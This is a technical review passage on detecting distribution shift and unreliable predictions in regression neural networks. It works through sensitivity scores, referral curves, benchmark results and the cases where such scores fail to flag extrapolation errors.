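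A tester who checks inputs in batches can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the average share of alarms that are false to a target α. The tester sorts the p-values of the m inputs in the batch, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure meets this target with conformal p-values, on average over calibration sets. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated it on space shuttle data with a target of 20%. In their test, 18% of the alarms were false and the detector caught 99% of the anomalies.

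The method needs a large calibration set when anomalies are rare. To flag 100 of 10,000 inputs with a target of 20%, the 100th smallest p-value must be at most 0.002. With n calibration inputs, no p-value can be below 1/(n + 1), so n must be at least 499. A false alarm here means an alarm about a familiar input, so an alarm about an OOD input counts as correct even if the model's prediction was accurate.

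### Referral curves

Often the user has another way to get an answer, such as a slower simulation or a human expert, but can't use it for every input. A referral curve shows how much a score helps in choosing which inputs to refer. The tester refers a growing share of the inputs to the other method, highest scores first, and plots the model's average error on the rest against the share referred. Hornauer and colleagues did this with pixels, removing the most uncertain ones step by step.

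For example, suppose that five predictions have errors of 4, 10, 1, 3 and 2, listed from the highest sensitivity to the lowest.

| Inputs referred | Average error of the rest, by sensitivity | By true error | At random, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Referring one input by sensitivity gains nothing, but referring two does as well as possible. A user who can refer only a fixed number of inputs should read the curve at that number. To compare scores overall, one can average each column, which gives 2.9, 2.2 and 4.0. Sensitivity achieves (4.0 − 2.9)/(4.0 − 2.2), or 61%, of the best possible improvement.

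The right error to plot depends on what the other method can improve. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, distinguish the total expected error from the regret, the part that the best possible predictor would avoid. For the machine that yields 8, 10 and 12 equally often, a prediction of 10 has an expected squared error of 2.67 but no regret, because no fixed prediction does better. At a noise-free setting where the model is off by 1, the squared error is only 1, but all of it is regret. Sending the noise-free case to a better model could therefore remove its whole error, while doing the same with the noisy case would gain nothing.

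Total error is the right measure if the aim is to avoid acting on any prediction that may be far off. Paplhám and colleagues prove that when a user limits both total error and regret, the best score is a weighted sum of noise and regret, with regret weighted at least as heavily as noise. Measuring regret usually requires several answers for each input, so they used images that many people had labeled.

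### Why shifts and errors need separate tests

The best possible score for detecting a shift is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), which compares how often the input x occurs in the OOD data and in the familiar data. The best score for reducing total error by referral is the model's expected error at x. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the ratio does not depend on how prediction errors are measured. It also doesn't depend on the model, so the best shift detector is the same for a poor model as for a perfect one, which has no errors to find.

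The disagreement also appears in practice. When Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 uncertainty methods, some that ranked near the top on one task ranked near the bottom on another. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector for image classifiers using the true labels, and tested it on 27 OOD data sets. It missed errors on familiar images and rejected many correct predictions on OOD ones. Its rejections were all justified only when the images belonged to new classes, because a classifier cannot predict a class it never learned. Plain regression has no equivalent type of input, since the model can return the right number even for a completely new kind of input.

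### A benchmark on crystals

In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) ran both kinds of test on regression networks that predict five properties of crystals, such as refractive index and stiffness. For each property, they split the materials by a chemical or structural rule, such as whether a material contains oxygen or has a cubic crystal structure. They trained on the larger group and used the smaller one as OOD data. With 15 rules and four network designs, this gave 264 settings after they dropped groups with fewer than 50 materials.

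*MOOD* tests 15 post-hoc detectors, all of which use the activations of the last hidden layer. Some measure the distance to training examples, while others estimate how dense the training data are around the input. None of them uses perturbations, so *MOOD* does not test sensitivity, but it does show how well the obvious alternatives work.

The detector with the highest average AUROC for detecting the OOD group, 0.531, finds the training example whose activations point in the most similar direction. The table shows six other detectors. The last column gives the share of the best possible improvement from referral, as in the example with five predictions.

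| Detector | AUROC for shift | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Density compared with neighbors (LOF) | 0.526 | 35% |
| Density from a normalizing flow | 0.520 | 29% |
| Reconstruction error (kernel PCA) | 0.512 | 37% |
| Ease of isolation by random cuts | 0.502 | 35% |
| Length of the activation vector | 0.500 | 14% |
| Boundary around the training data (one-class SVM) | 0.496 | 32% |

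The one-class SVM was useless for detecting the shift but achieved about a third of the possible improvement from referral. Anyone judging it by AUROC alone would have dismissed it. The referral results come from one of the three training runs and 257 of the settings. Yu and colleagues stress that even 37% leaves most unreliable predictions unflagged.

The AUROCs were low partly because many of the shifts did not reduce the network's accuracy. In 111 of the 264 settings, its average error on the OOD group was no higher than on familiar materials. Highly symmetric crystals, for instance, often lie near the center of the training data. In the other 153 settings, the best detector's AUROC tended to rise by about 0.18 for each doubling of the ratio of OOD error to familiar error.

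Another reason is that the networks had discarded the relevant information. Yu and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden activations, with the correct labels, to separate familiar from OOD materials. For refractive index and shear stiffness, these classifiers reached an average AUROC of about 0.60, and close to 1 in some settings. For the other three properties, they stayed near 0.50, which is chance level. A network that predicts resistance to compression, for example, may need little more than a material's density and the average stiffness of its bonds.

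When a sensitivity test adds noise to the last hidden layer, its score depends only on the activations there. It therefore cannot detect a shift that has no effect on those activations. Perturbing the input or the earlier weights could still reveal such a shift.

### Classifier scores on a single output

Several popular detectors use a classifier's raw class scores and don't work when a network has only one output. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the highest softmax probability is the same for every input. The energy score is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores. With a single output f(x), it reduces to −f(x), so it would flag inputs just for having a low prediction.

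ViM combines class scores with a measure of how far the hidden activations lie from their usual subspace. Regression networks have no class scores, so Yu and colleagues could keep only the distance measure, which had an average AUROC of 0.509. ASH sets the weakest activations to zero, which suits the sparse activation patterns that softmax training tends to produce. Combining ASH with a nearest-neighbor distance on the regression networks gave an AUROC of 0.516, compared with 0.512 for the distance alone. Yu and colleagues suggest that the length of the activation vector failed because it reflects the size of the predicted value more than the familiarity of the input.

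### Neural activation coverage for regression

In *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026) adapted another classifier method, neural activation coverage, to regression. The method records which activity levels are common for each neuron on familiar data.

1. Run a familiar input and compute a pseudo-loss L from the network's output.
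2. For each chosen neuron with activation z, compute z × ∂L/∂z and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Repeat this for all the calibration inputs, and make a histogram of the results for each neuron.
4. For a new input, look up how common each neuron's value is and average over the neurons in a layer. Add up the layers and take the inverse as the uncertainty.

For classifiers, L compares the class probabilities with a uniform distribution. For regression, Franke and colleagues instead use the distance between the prediction and the average output on the calibration set, measured in standard deviations. For a single output with mean ȳ and standard deviation s, this is L = |f(x) − ȳ|/s, so ∂L/∂z is plus or minus (∂f/∂z)/s. The method therefore uses the prediction's sensitivity to each neuron. Unlike a sensitivity test, it flags values that are rare on familiar data, so an unusually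 low sensitivity can raise the score as well as a high one.

On six of ten small tabular data sets, the new score had a higher correlation with the OOD label than MC-dropout or an ensemble of ten networks. On familiar data, it had the lowest correlation with squared error of the three methods in seven of the ten sets. Franke and colleagues take this as a sign that the score responds to unfamiliar inputs and not to ordinary errors. The lower correlation with error also makes the score a poor choice for deciding which familiar inputs to refer.

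The detection result comes from an easy test. The researchers made OOD inputs by raising every feature by about four standard deviations, so averaging the standardized features would detect nearly all of them. They also tuned their method on OOD inputs made the same way, which breaks the rule in step 5 of the threshold procedure. Inputs whose features have normal values individually but are combined in unusual ways would be a harder and more informative test.

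### Comparing sensitivity with a simpler score

A perturbation test takes many model runs, so it should add information that a score needing fewer runs doesn't provide. Kalita and Singh checked this for image classifiers in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026). They made six mild changes to each image, such as rotating it by two degrees or blurring it slightly. Their consistency score combines how often the predicted class stayed the same with how little the confidence changed.

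On clean images, the consistency score was worse at finding errors than the highest class probability, which takes only one run. Across 16 networks that used pretrained features, its average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876, and it took 8 to 15 times as long. Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. A change to the image can alter the predicted class only if the gap between the two highest raw scores is at most √2 times the size of the change in the raw scores. The gap can be computed from the unperturbed output alone. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the change separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515.

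That last figure is the most relevant to regression, because a plain regression network has no gap between classes and its sensitivity is just the size of the output change. In these classifiers, that size alone carried almost no information about errors. But predicting whether a classification is correct differs from predicting whether a numerical error is small, so the result may not hold for regression.

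Consistency did beat the gap by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC on images with added noise, where the classifiers were overconfident. But the benefit of adding it to the confidence scores depended on having labeled examples of a similar shift. AUROC rose by 0.13 when Kalita and Singh fitted the combined score on the same type of corruption, but by only 0.002 when they fitted it on all the other families of corruption and tested it on noise. This is why step 5 calls for new shifts.

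For regression, the natural baseline is the distance from the input to the nearest training point, in the input space or a hidden layer. If the training data are unavailable, the calibration inputs can take their place. The prediction's distance from its average and the length of the input vector are also useful baselines, since several sensitivity scores grow with them.

A correlation between sensitivity and error over the whole data set doesn't show that sensitivity adds information beyond such a baseline. In this example, three inputs are close to the training data and three are far from it.

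| Distance to training data | Sensitivity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Large | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 2.3, 2.1, 2.2 |

Over all six inputs, the Spearman correlation between sensitivity and error is 0.66. Within each row it is −0.5, so adding sensitivity would worsen error predictions for anyone who knows the distance. A tester can run the same check by grouping labeled inputs with similar distances and computing the correlation within each group. Local ensembles passed a related test in the experiment with broken collinearity, but that test covered only detection.

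### Leaks between training and test data

A mistake in building a benchmark can also make a detector look better or worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes such a mistake in a test on a network that classifies scanned documents. The perturbation detector being tested switches off parts of the network in 25 different ways and records how the internal representation shifts. When memos were the OOD class, its AUROC was 0.326, far below chance.

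A data leak lowered the detector's AUROC rather than inflating it. The network had been trained on memos, and the detector's sample of familiar documents also contained them, so the detector gave memos ordinary scores. The benchmark counted this as failure. After the researcher removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

Even then, the perturbations added little. A plain distance between internal representations, adjusted for how much they normally vary, reached an AUROC of 0.937 on the same memos. In 12 clean tests, the perturbation detector beat this distance only twice, once by 0.008 and once when its own AUROC was just 0.595. The part of its score that measured the response to perturbation was the weakest in every test.

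The same paper retracts an earlier finding that the detector performed increasingly worse than a classifier trained with OOD labels as the OOD data became more similar to the training data. The original correlation was −0.79, but the measure of similarity was itself a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035. A regression study could make the same error by using model disagreement both to define how extreme a shift is and to detect it.

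Leaks can easily occur in regression too. A materials network tested on nitrides may have been pretrained on nitrides, and a medical data set may include several scans of the same patient. If some of those scans are in the training set and others in the calibration set, the calibration scores may be too low and the alarm will go off too often for new patients. The remedy is to split the data by patient or material family and retrain without the group that serves as OOD data. Someone who has downloaded a finished model can't retrain it, but can test it on measurements made after its release.

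## Wrong predictions that sensitivity does not flag

No threshold can flag a wrong prediction whose sensitivity score is ordinary. Suppose the true function is x² and the training inputs lie between −1 and 1. A ReLU network can follow the curve closely on that interval with many short straight pieces. If the network has no kinks beyond x = 1, its predictions continue along the last piece, which is close to the tangent 2x − 1.

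| Input x | True value | Prediction | Error | Input slope | Standard deviation under weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.41τ |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.16τ |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | 81 | 2 | 10.05τ |

For the last column, we write the prediction as a + bx, with a = −1 and b = 2, and add independent noise of standard deviation τ to a and b. The resulting change in the prediction has variance τ²(1 + x²).

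Input sensitivity does not detect the growing error, because the slope is 2 at all three inputs. Weight sensitivity rises with distance, but much more slowly than the error. Scaled to match the error of 4 at x = 3, it would be 12.7 at x = 10, where the error is 81. It also grows with distance from zero rather than from the training data. With training inputs between 100 and 101, the same noise would change predictions on the training inputs by about 100τ and the prediction at x = 0 by only τ.

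Now suppose that the true function is x² up to x = 1 and 2x − 1 beyond it. The training data are the same, so the network and all its scores are the same, but every error beyond x = 1 is now zero. No test can distinguish these two cases without information about the true function outside the training range.

### Straight lines far from the data

Every ReLU network eventually behaves like this. It divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear on each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a path leading straight away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The regions are convex, so the path cannot return to one it has left, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually stay in one.

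Far enough out in any direction, a ReLU network becomes linear and its input gradient stays constant. If this happens before 1,000, input sensitivity can't distinguish an input at 1,000 from one at 1,000,000 in the same direction. Hein and colleagues use this result to show that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction as the input moves outward. They note that this doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded.

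The proof does not show how far out the last kink lies. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it is usually close to the training data. They trained ReLU networks on quadratic functions and on sums of cosines, square roots or absolute values, with up to eight inputs. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, they drew 5,000 random directions and followed the predictions outward from the edge of the training data for a distance of ten times the training range. A straight line fitted these predictions with an R² above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. A straight line fitted to a parabola over the same distance would have an R² of only about 0.95.

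They also prove that, for two-layer networks, the slope along any direction approaches a constant, with a gap that shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps.

The networks therefore extrapolated badly on quadratics, cosines and square roots. They could extrapolate the sum of absolute values correctly, because that function is linear along every direction from the origin. They also did well on linear functions when the training data surrounded the origin, but the errors were much larger when one feature was constant in training or some features had only positive or only negative values. Straight-line extrapolation is correct for some tasks and badly wrong for others, and the network's slope alone doesn't show which.

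### Predictions that go flat

In other networks the slope shrinks outside the training range, so sensitivity can fall while the error grows. The tanh function, for example, levels off at −1 and 1. Suppose the true function is y = x and a one-neuron network computes f(x) = 2·tanh(0.5x). For x between −1 and 1, its error is less than 0.08.

| Input x | Prediction | Error | Input slope | Norm of the weight gradient |
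|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.18 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 0.0002 | 1.00 |

Both kinds of sensitivity are lowest where the error is largest, so an alarm triggered by high sensitivity would flag x = 1 before x = 10. The bright knee scans with a low Lipschitz ratio and a high error may have been an example of this. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated well when the true function was a tanh and the training range was wide enough, but not on the other functions they tried.

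Radial basis function (RBF) networks also become flat far from their training data, because they add up bell-shaped bumps centered on training examples and every bump is close to zero there. Hein and colleagues prove that an RBF classifier therefore gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from its data, which is a useful warning that the input is unfamiliar. An RBF regression network only returns a number near zero. At a distance of 3, a bump of the form exp(−r²) has a value of 0.0001 and a slope of 0.0007, so the prediction would barely change if noise were added to the input or to the bump's peak height.

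A network's predictions can be nearly constant even where it has training data. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025) trained a network on 5,000 points, about half from each side of a function that equals sin(πx/2) for negative x and sin(25πx) for positive x. The network learned the slow wave well, but its predictions for the fast wave collapsed toward the average of about zero. The function's slope reaches 79 on the fast side, but a flat prediction has a slope of zero. An accurate network's slope reaches 1.6 on the slow side, so sensitivity scores based on input noise would be highest in the half that the network got right.

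### Drift toward a constant

The predictions of networks with many inputs, such as image pixels, often flatten in another way. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that these networks' predictions tend to approach a constant as the inputs become less familiar. That constant is often close to the "optimal constant solution", the best prediction to make without seeing the input. For squared error, this is the average training label, so for labels of 2, 4 and 9 the optimal constant is 5.

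The researchers trained networks on eight data sets, seven of images and one of text, with three losses. Some networks learned to classify with the usual cross-entropy loss. Others used squared error to predict the reward for each answer to a classification question: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. For the two data sets with continuous labels, one of skin lesion images and one of faces, the networks output a mean and a standard deviation and were trained with a Gaussian loss. The tests therefore did not include plain squared-error regression on a continuous label, although the reward networks come close to it.

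Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The better this classifier did, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant. The trend held across losses, architectures and kinds of shift, with some exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

They traced the cause in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix, and after training these matrices respond mainly to the few directions in which the features of familiar inputs lie. The features of OOD images lay more outside those directions, so their products with the weights were smaller, especially in the later layers, and the layers' constant offsets dominated the output. When they set the features at a late layer to zero, the offsets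 alone produced an output close to the optimal constant.

This doesn't contradict the straight lines that Xu and colleagues found, because they moved low-dimensional inputs farther and farther from the origin, while Kang and colleagues rotated, corrupted or replaced images.

Kang and colleagues measured predictions but not sensitivities, so we can only infer the effect on a perturbation test. Smaller activations should weaken the response to weight noise and dropout. Noise on the last layer's weights changes the prediction in proportion to the length of the activation vector, so if that length drops from 10 to 2, sensitivity to this noise falls by a factor of five. This might help explain why, in one of the depth models, MC-dropout gave most indoor scenes lower uncertainty than familiar roads.

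The effect on input noise is less clear. Suppose the output is 5 + a₁, where a₁ is the first of two activations. The activations (3, 0) give 8 and (0, 3) give only the constant 5, but a small change in a₁ changes the output by the same amount in both cases.

The drift does little harm if the true values are also near the average. But a model that predicts the average price of $300,000 for a $2 million mansion is off by $1.7 million. That prediction doesn't look odd by itself, because many ordinary houses cost about $300,000. In a large batch, the drift may be visible because the predictions would vary less than they do on familiar houses.

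### Inputs the network has learned to ignore

A network's prediction can't respond to an extreme value of a feature the network has learned to ignore. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort et al., 2020) illustrates this with two features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a label that depends only on the sign of the first. The best classifier ignores the second feature, so it gives the input (1, 1000) the same prediction as any other input whose first value is 1, even though 1000 is far outside the training data.

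Whether it is right to ignore the second feature's value depends on what the feature measures. The value doesn't matter if it is the temperature on a distant planet, but if it is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know about it.

In a regression version, every training label equals x₁ and the model is f(x) = x₁. Its input gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, so (1, 1000) and (1, 0) get the same sensitivity score under input noise. If x₂ is the planet's temperature, the prediction of 1 at (1, 1000) is correct. But if the true function is y = x₁ + max(0, x₂ − 10), where x₂ matters only above 10, the true value is 991 and the model is wrong by 990.

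Sensitivity to ordinary weight noise does rise here, because the derivative of the prediction with respect to the weight on x₂ is x₂ itself, which is 1000. But it rises just as much for the planet's temperature. In a deeper network whose first layer removes x₂, noise in the later layers would not reveal the extreme value.

van Amersfoort and colleagues respond to the problem by training the network to stay sensitive. Their classifier, DUQ, computes a feature vector for each input and uses the distance to the nearest class center as its uncertainty. This fails if the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto familiar features, which they call feature collapse. They therefore add a penalty to the training loss,

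λ(‖g‖² − 1)²,

where g is the input gradient of the summed class scores and λ sets the strength. The penalty discourages slopes below 1 as well as slopes above 1. On a toy data set of two interlocking crescents, this made the classifier uncertain everywhere away from the data. A version that only discouraged steep slopes did much worse, as did training without any penalty.

The penalty doesn't ensure that the network responds to every feature. For example, f(x) = x₁ ignores x₂ but incurs no penalty, because its gradient, (1, 0), has length 1. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty has no effect at right angles to the gradient, and that they can't fully explain why it works so well in practice.

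Forced sensitivity can also reduce accuracy, because the network has to represent changes that are irrelevant to the task. If the regression model above had to give x₂ a weight of 0.5, its mean squared error on familiar inputs would rise from 0 to 0.25. Van Amersfoort and colleagues warn of this trade-off, but report that DUQ's accuracy is competitive with that of ordinary classifiers. The penalty works only during training, so it can't help with a model that is already trained.

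### Errors that every nearby model shares

Perturbing the weights shows how much similar models disagree, so it can't reveal a mistake they all make. Suppose the training labels come from a scale that reads 2 kg too high. Adding 2 to the output offset of a network trained on correct labels makes it fit the wrong labels exactly as well as it fitted the correct ones. Its gradients with respect to the inputs and the weights don't change, so every sensitivity score stays the same even though every prediction is 2 kg higher. This error is part of the unknown bias C in the bound on perturbed predictions, and the variance of those predictions doesn't reveal it.

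The straight line beyond x = 1 can also be a shared error, even for a test that uses only fit-preserving weight changes. Suppose all the network's kinks lie among the training inputs and at least two training points lie on its last straight piece. Those points determine the line and therefore the prediction at x = 10. Every nearby network that still fits them predicts 19, so the local-ensemble score is zero once the test has removed all the curved directions. In the collinear example, by contrast, the training data left a direction in weight space unconstrained, and the test could detect it. The same would happen here if the network had a neuron that switches on only beyond x = 1.5, because changing that neuron's outgoing weight would alter the prediction at x = 10 without affecting the fit.

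Retraining doesn't solve the problem either. Pastore and Carnini (2020) show this with the same parabola in *Extrapolating from neural network models*. They trained a ReLU network with eight hidden neurons on points of x² between 0 and 1. Its mean squared error on those points was about 0.00005, but beyond x = 1 its predictions continued in a straight line. They then trained 100 such networks on different random selections of the data and drew error bars around the middle 68% of the predictions. The bars widened quickly outside the training range, but they contained the true curve only up to about x = 1.25. Error bars made by switching off one random neuron at a time stopped containing the curve at about the same point.

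All 100 networks continue in a straight line. Their predictions spread because the lines differ in height and slope, but none of them captures the missing curvature. The ideal tangent 2x − 1 is off by only 0.06 at x = 1.25 but by 1 at x = 2.

When the researchers gave the network x² as a second input, it extrapolated far better between 1 and 2. They could choose this input because they knew the true function. They also note that irrelevant extra features can make a network worse.

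Pastore and Carnini ran a more realistic test using the masses of atomic nuclei. Physicists have measured these masses for about 2,400 isotopes and need them for many more, but a network's predictions for unmeasured isotopes can't be checked against measurements. Pastore and Carnini therefore computed binding energies from two existing physical models, trained networks on the computed values for the measured isotopes, and compared the networks with the physical models beyond that range. For one of the models, a formula with five terms, the network's typical error was about 0.05 MeV per particle on the training data and 0.1 MeV on held-out isotopes. They warn that an error bar based on the held-out isotopes clearly understates the uncertainty outside the training range. The extrapolated values also depended strongly on the random starting weights and the data split, so the good agreement for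 some unmeasured nuclei was accidental.

They describe their error bars as lower bounds on the extrapolation error. This is a warning that the bars leave out some sources of error. It is not a proven inequality, because an extrapolated line can happen to cross the true curve, and at that point the error is zero however wide the bar is.

### Combining the slope with the training density

One way to improve a sensitivity score is to add information about where the training inputs lie. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, do this with a Stein operator, a formula built from a probability distribution so that its average over that distribution is zero. Their score for an input x is

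r(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x)·∇f(x),

where ∇f is the input gradient, Δf is the sum of the model's second derivatives and p is the density of the training inputs. The vector ∇log p points toward denser data and typically gets longer as x moves away from them. For a smooth model, r averages to zero over the training inputs, and a clearly different value suggests a shift that the model responds to.

If the training inputs have a standard normal distribution, ∇log p(x) is −x. A ReLU network whose slope stays at 2 then has r = −2 at x = 1, −6 at x = 3 and −20 at x = 10, so the magnitude of r grows as x moves away from 0.

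In practice the density is unknown, so Kozyra and Reinert estimate ∇log p with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. Because this estimate is imperfect, they subtract the average score on held-out training inputs. The subtraction matters for ReLU regression even when the density is known exactly. A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero away from its kinks, so Kozyra and Reinert suggest dropping Δf. For f(x) = |x|, this leaves −|x|, which averages −0.8 instead of zero because the curvature at the kink is missing. Subtracting the average brings the mean back to zero.

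For a test distribution q, the average of r equals the average of −∇f·∇log(q/p), so it depends only on the part of the shift that lies along the model's gradient. Kozyra and Reinert demonstrated this in the one regression experiment. They trained a small ReLU network to predict y = x₂ − x₁ from standard normal inputs, then moved the test inputs a distance of 10 in different directions. Moving along (1, 1) leaves y unchanged, and the score stayed near zero. The score and the prediction error both peaked when the inputs moved along (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Input density was about equally low in every direction, so it could not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

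The score agrees with the error only because the network has learned x₂ − x₁ imperfectly. A network that had learned it exactly would have the gradient (−1, 1), so a shift of 10 along (1, −1) would still produce an average score of about 14. Its error would be zero, so the score would be a false alarm like those in the pH example.

*TASTE* fails in the same two cases as the gradient. For the model f(x) = x₁ at the input (1, 1000), ∇log p is (−1, −1000) and ∇f is (1, 0), so r is −1, the same as at (1, 0). For the tanh network, r is −1.15 at x = 1 and −0.002 at x = 10, where the error is 8.

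The evidence on single inputs comes from image classifiers. Across a broad set of shifts to small photographs, *TASTE* had an average AUROC of 0.630, compared with 0.608 for the best of nine other detectors. On entirely different kinds of images, it reached 0.765, while the length of ∇log p alone reached 0.445, so the model's gradient added a lot to the density information there. Kozyra and Reinert caution that they have no simple way to check whether a density estimate is accurate enough, and that a guarantee about averages doesn't ensure reliable detection of individual inputs.

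### Testing the prediction together with its input

Raonić and colleagues drop the gradient and test whether a prediction is plausible for its input. They train a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, separately from the regression model. For a new x, they compute the prediction f(x) and estimate the log-likelihood of the pair, which has two parts:

log p(x, f(x)) = log p(x) + log p(f(x) | x).

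The term log p(x) is low for an unfamiliar input, and log p(f(x) | x) is low for a prediction that doesn't suit the input. Their sum is computed by following the diffusion model's path from the data back to pure noise and tracking how much the path stretches or compresses the space.

This can flag several cases that a gradient misses. The pair (10, 2.00) from the tanh network and the input (1, 1000) both lie far from every training pair. On the fast sine wave, the diffusion model spread its probability over the whole range from −1 to 1, so a prediction near zero there gets a lower likelihood than an accurate prediction on the slow side.

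The table shows results on four scientific prediction tasks. A prediction counts as a large error if its error is greater than 95% of those on a small sample of training data. The AUROC measures how well the likelihood separates large errors from small ones. The last two columns give shares of all test predictions. A prediction triggers an alarm if its likelihood is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the sample's median.

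| Task | AUROC | Large error, no alarm | Alarm, small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 0.936 | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Fluid flow, trained on one kind of starting state | 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Fluid flow, trained on three kinds | 0.992 | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Humidity 12 hours ahead | 0.992 | 3.4% | 1.0% |

The humidity model was trained on South American data, and its errors were much larger in Africa and Asia. Much of the high AUROC could therefore come from distinguishing South America from the other two regions.

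The fluid model trained on three kinds of starting state is a stronger test because it made large errors on one of those kinds. The likelihood of the input alone, log p(x), was highest for that kind. An alarm based on log p(x) classified only 40% of predictions correctly, compared with 95% for the joint likelihood. However, the researchers set the alarm threshold using only samples from the other two kinds because they knew the errors on the third were large, which a user without true answers could not have known.

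On the wave task, for a network trained with dropout, the joint likelihood had an AUROC of 0.955. MC-dropout, a perturbation test, reached 0.526 with 32 runs and 0.642 with two. More runs should make a variance estimate more accurate, so the lower score with 32 runs casts some doubt on the comparison. A version of MC-dropout that adapts its dropout rates reached 0.816.

The theoretical argument for the method is informal, as the researchers acknowledge. It starts from a model with a small average loss on familiar data. If that average is 0.0001, at most 1% of familiar cases can have a loss above 0.01. For the rest, if the density p(x, y) is at most 1, the loss times the density is also at most 0.01, so the loss is at most 0.01/p(x, y). This bound allows larger losses where data are rare. But the 1% is measured over the training distribution, so the exceptions could include every OOD input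 the model receives. The densities in the experiments also exceed 1, since the reported log-likelihoods are positive. Multiplying the bound by a constant would fix this step if the density has an upper limit.

A low likelihood doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong either. The pair (3, 5) from the ReLU network is unlike any training pair between −1 and 1, so its likelihood is low whether the true value at x = 3 is 9 or 5. An extreme temperature on the distant planet would also trigger the warning.

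The likelihoods don't show which of several regression models is best. On the wave task, one architecture had higher likelihoods than two others but also larger errors. The method also requires the training data and a second network. It can't find faults in the data, because a diffusion model trained on labels from the faulty scale would give a high likelihood to predictions that are 2 kg too high.
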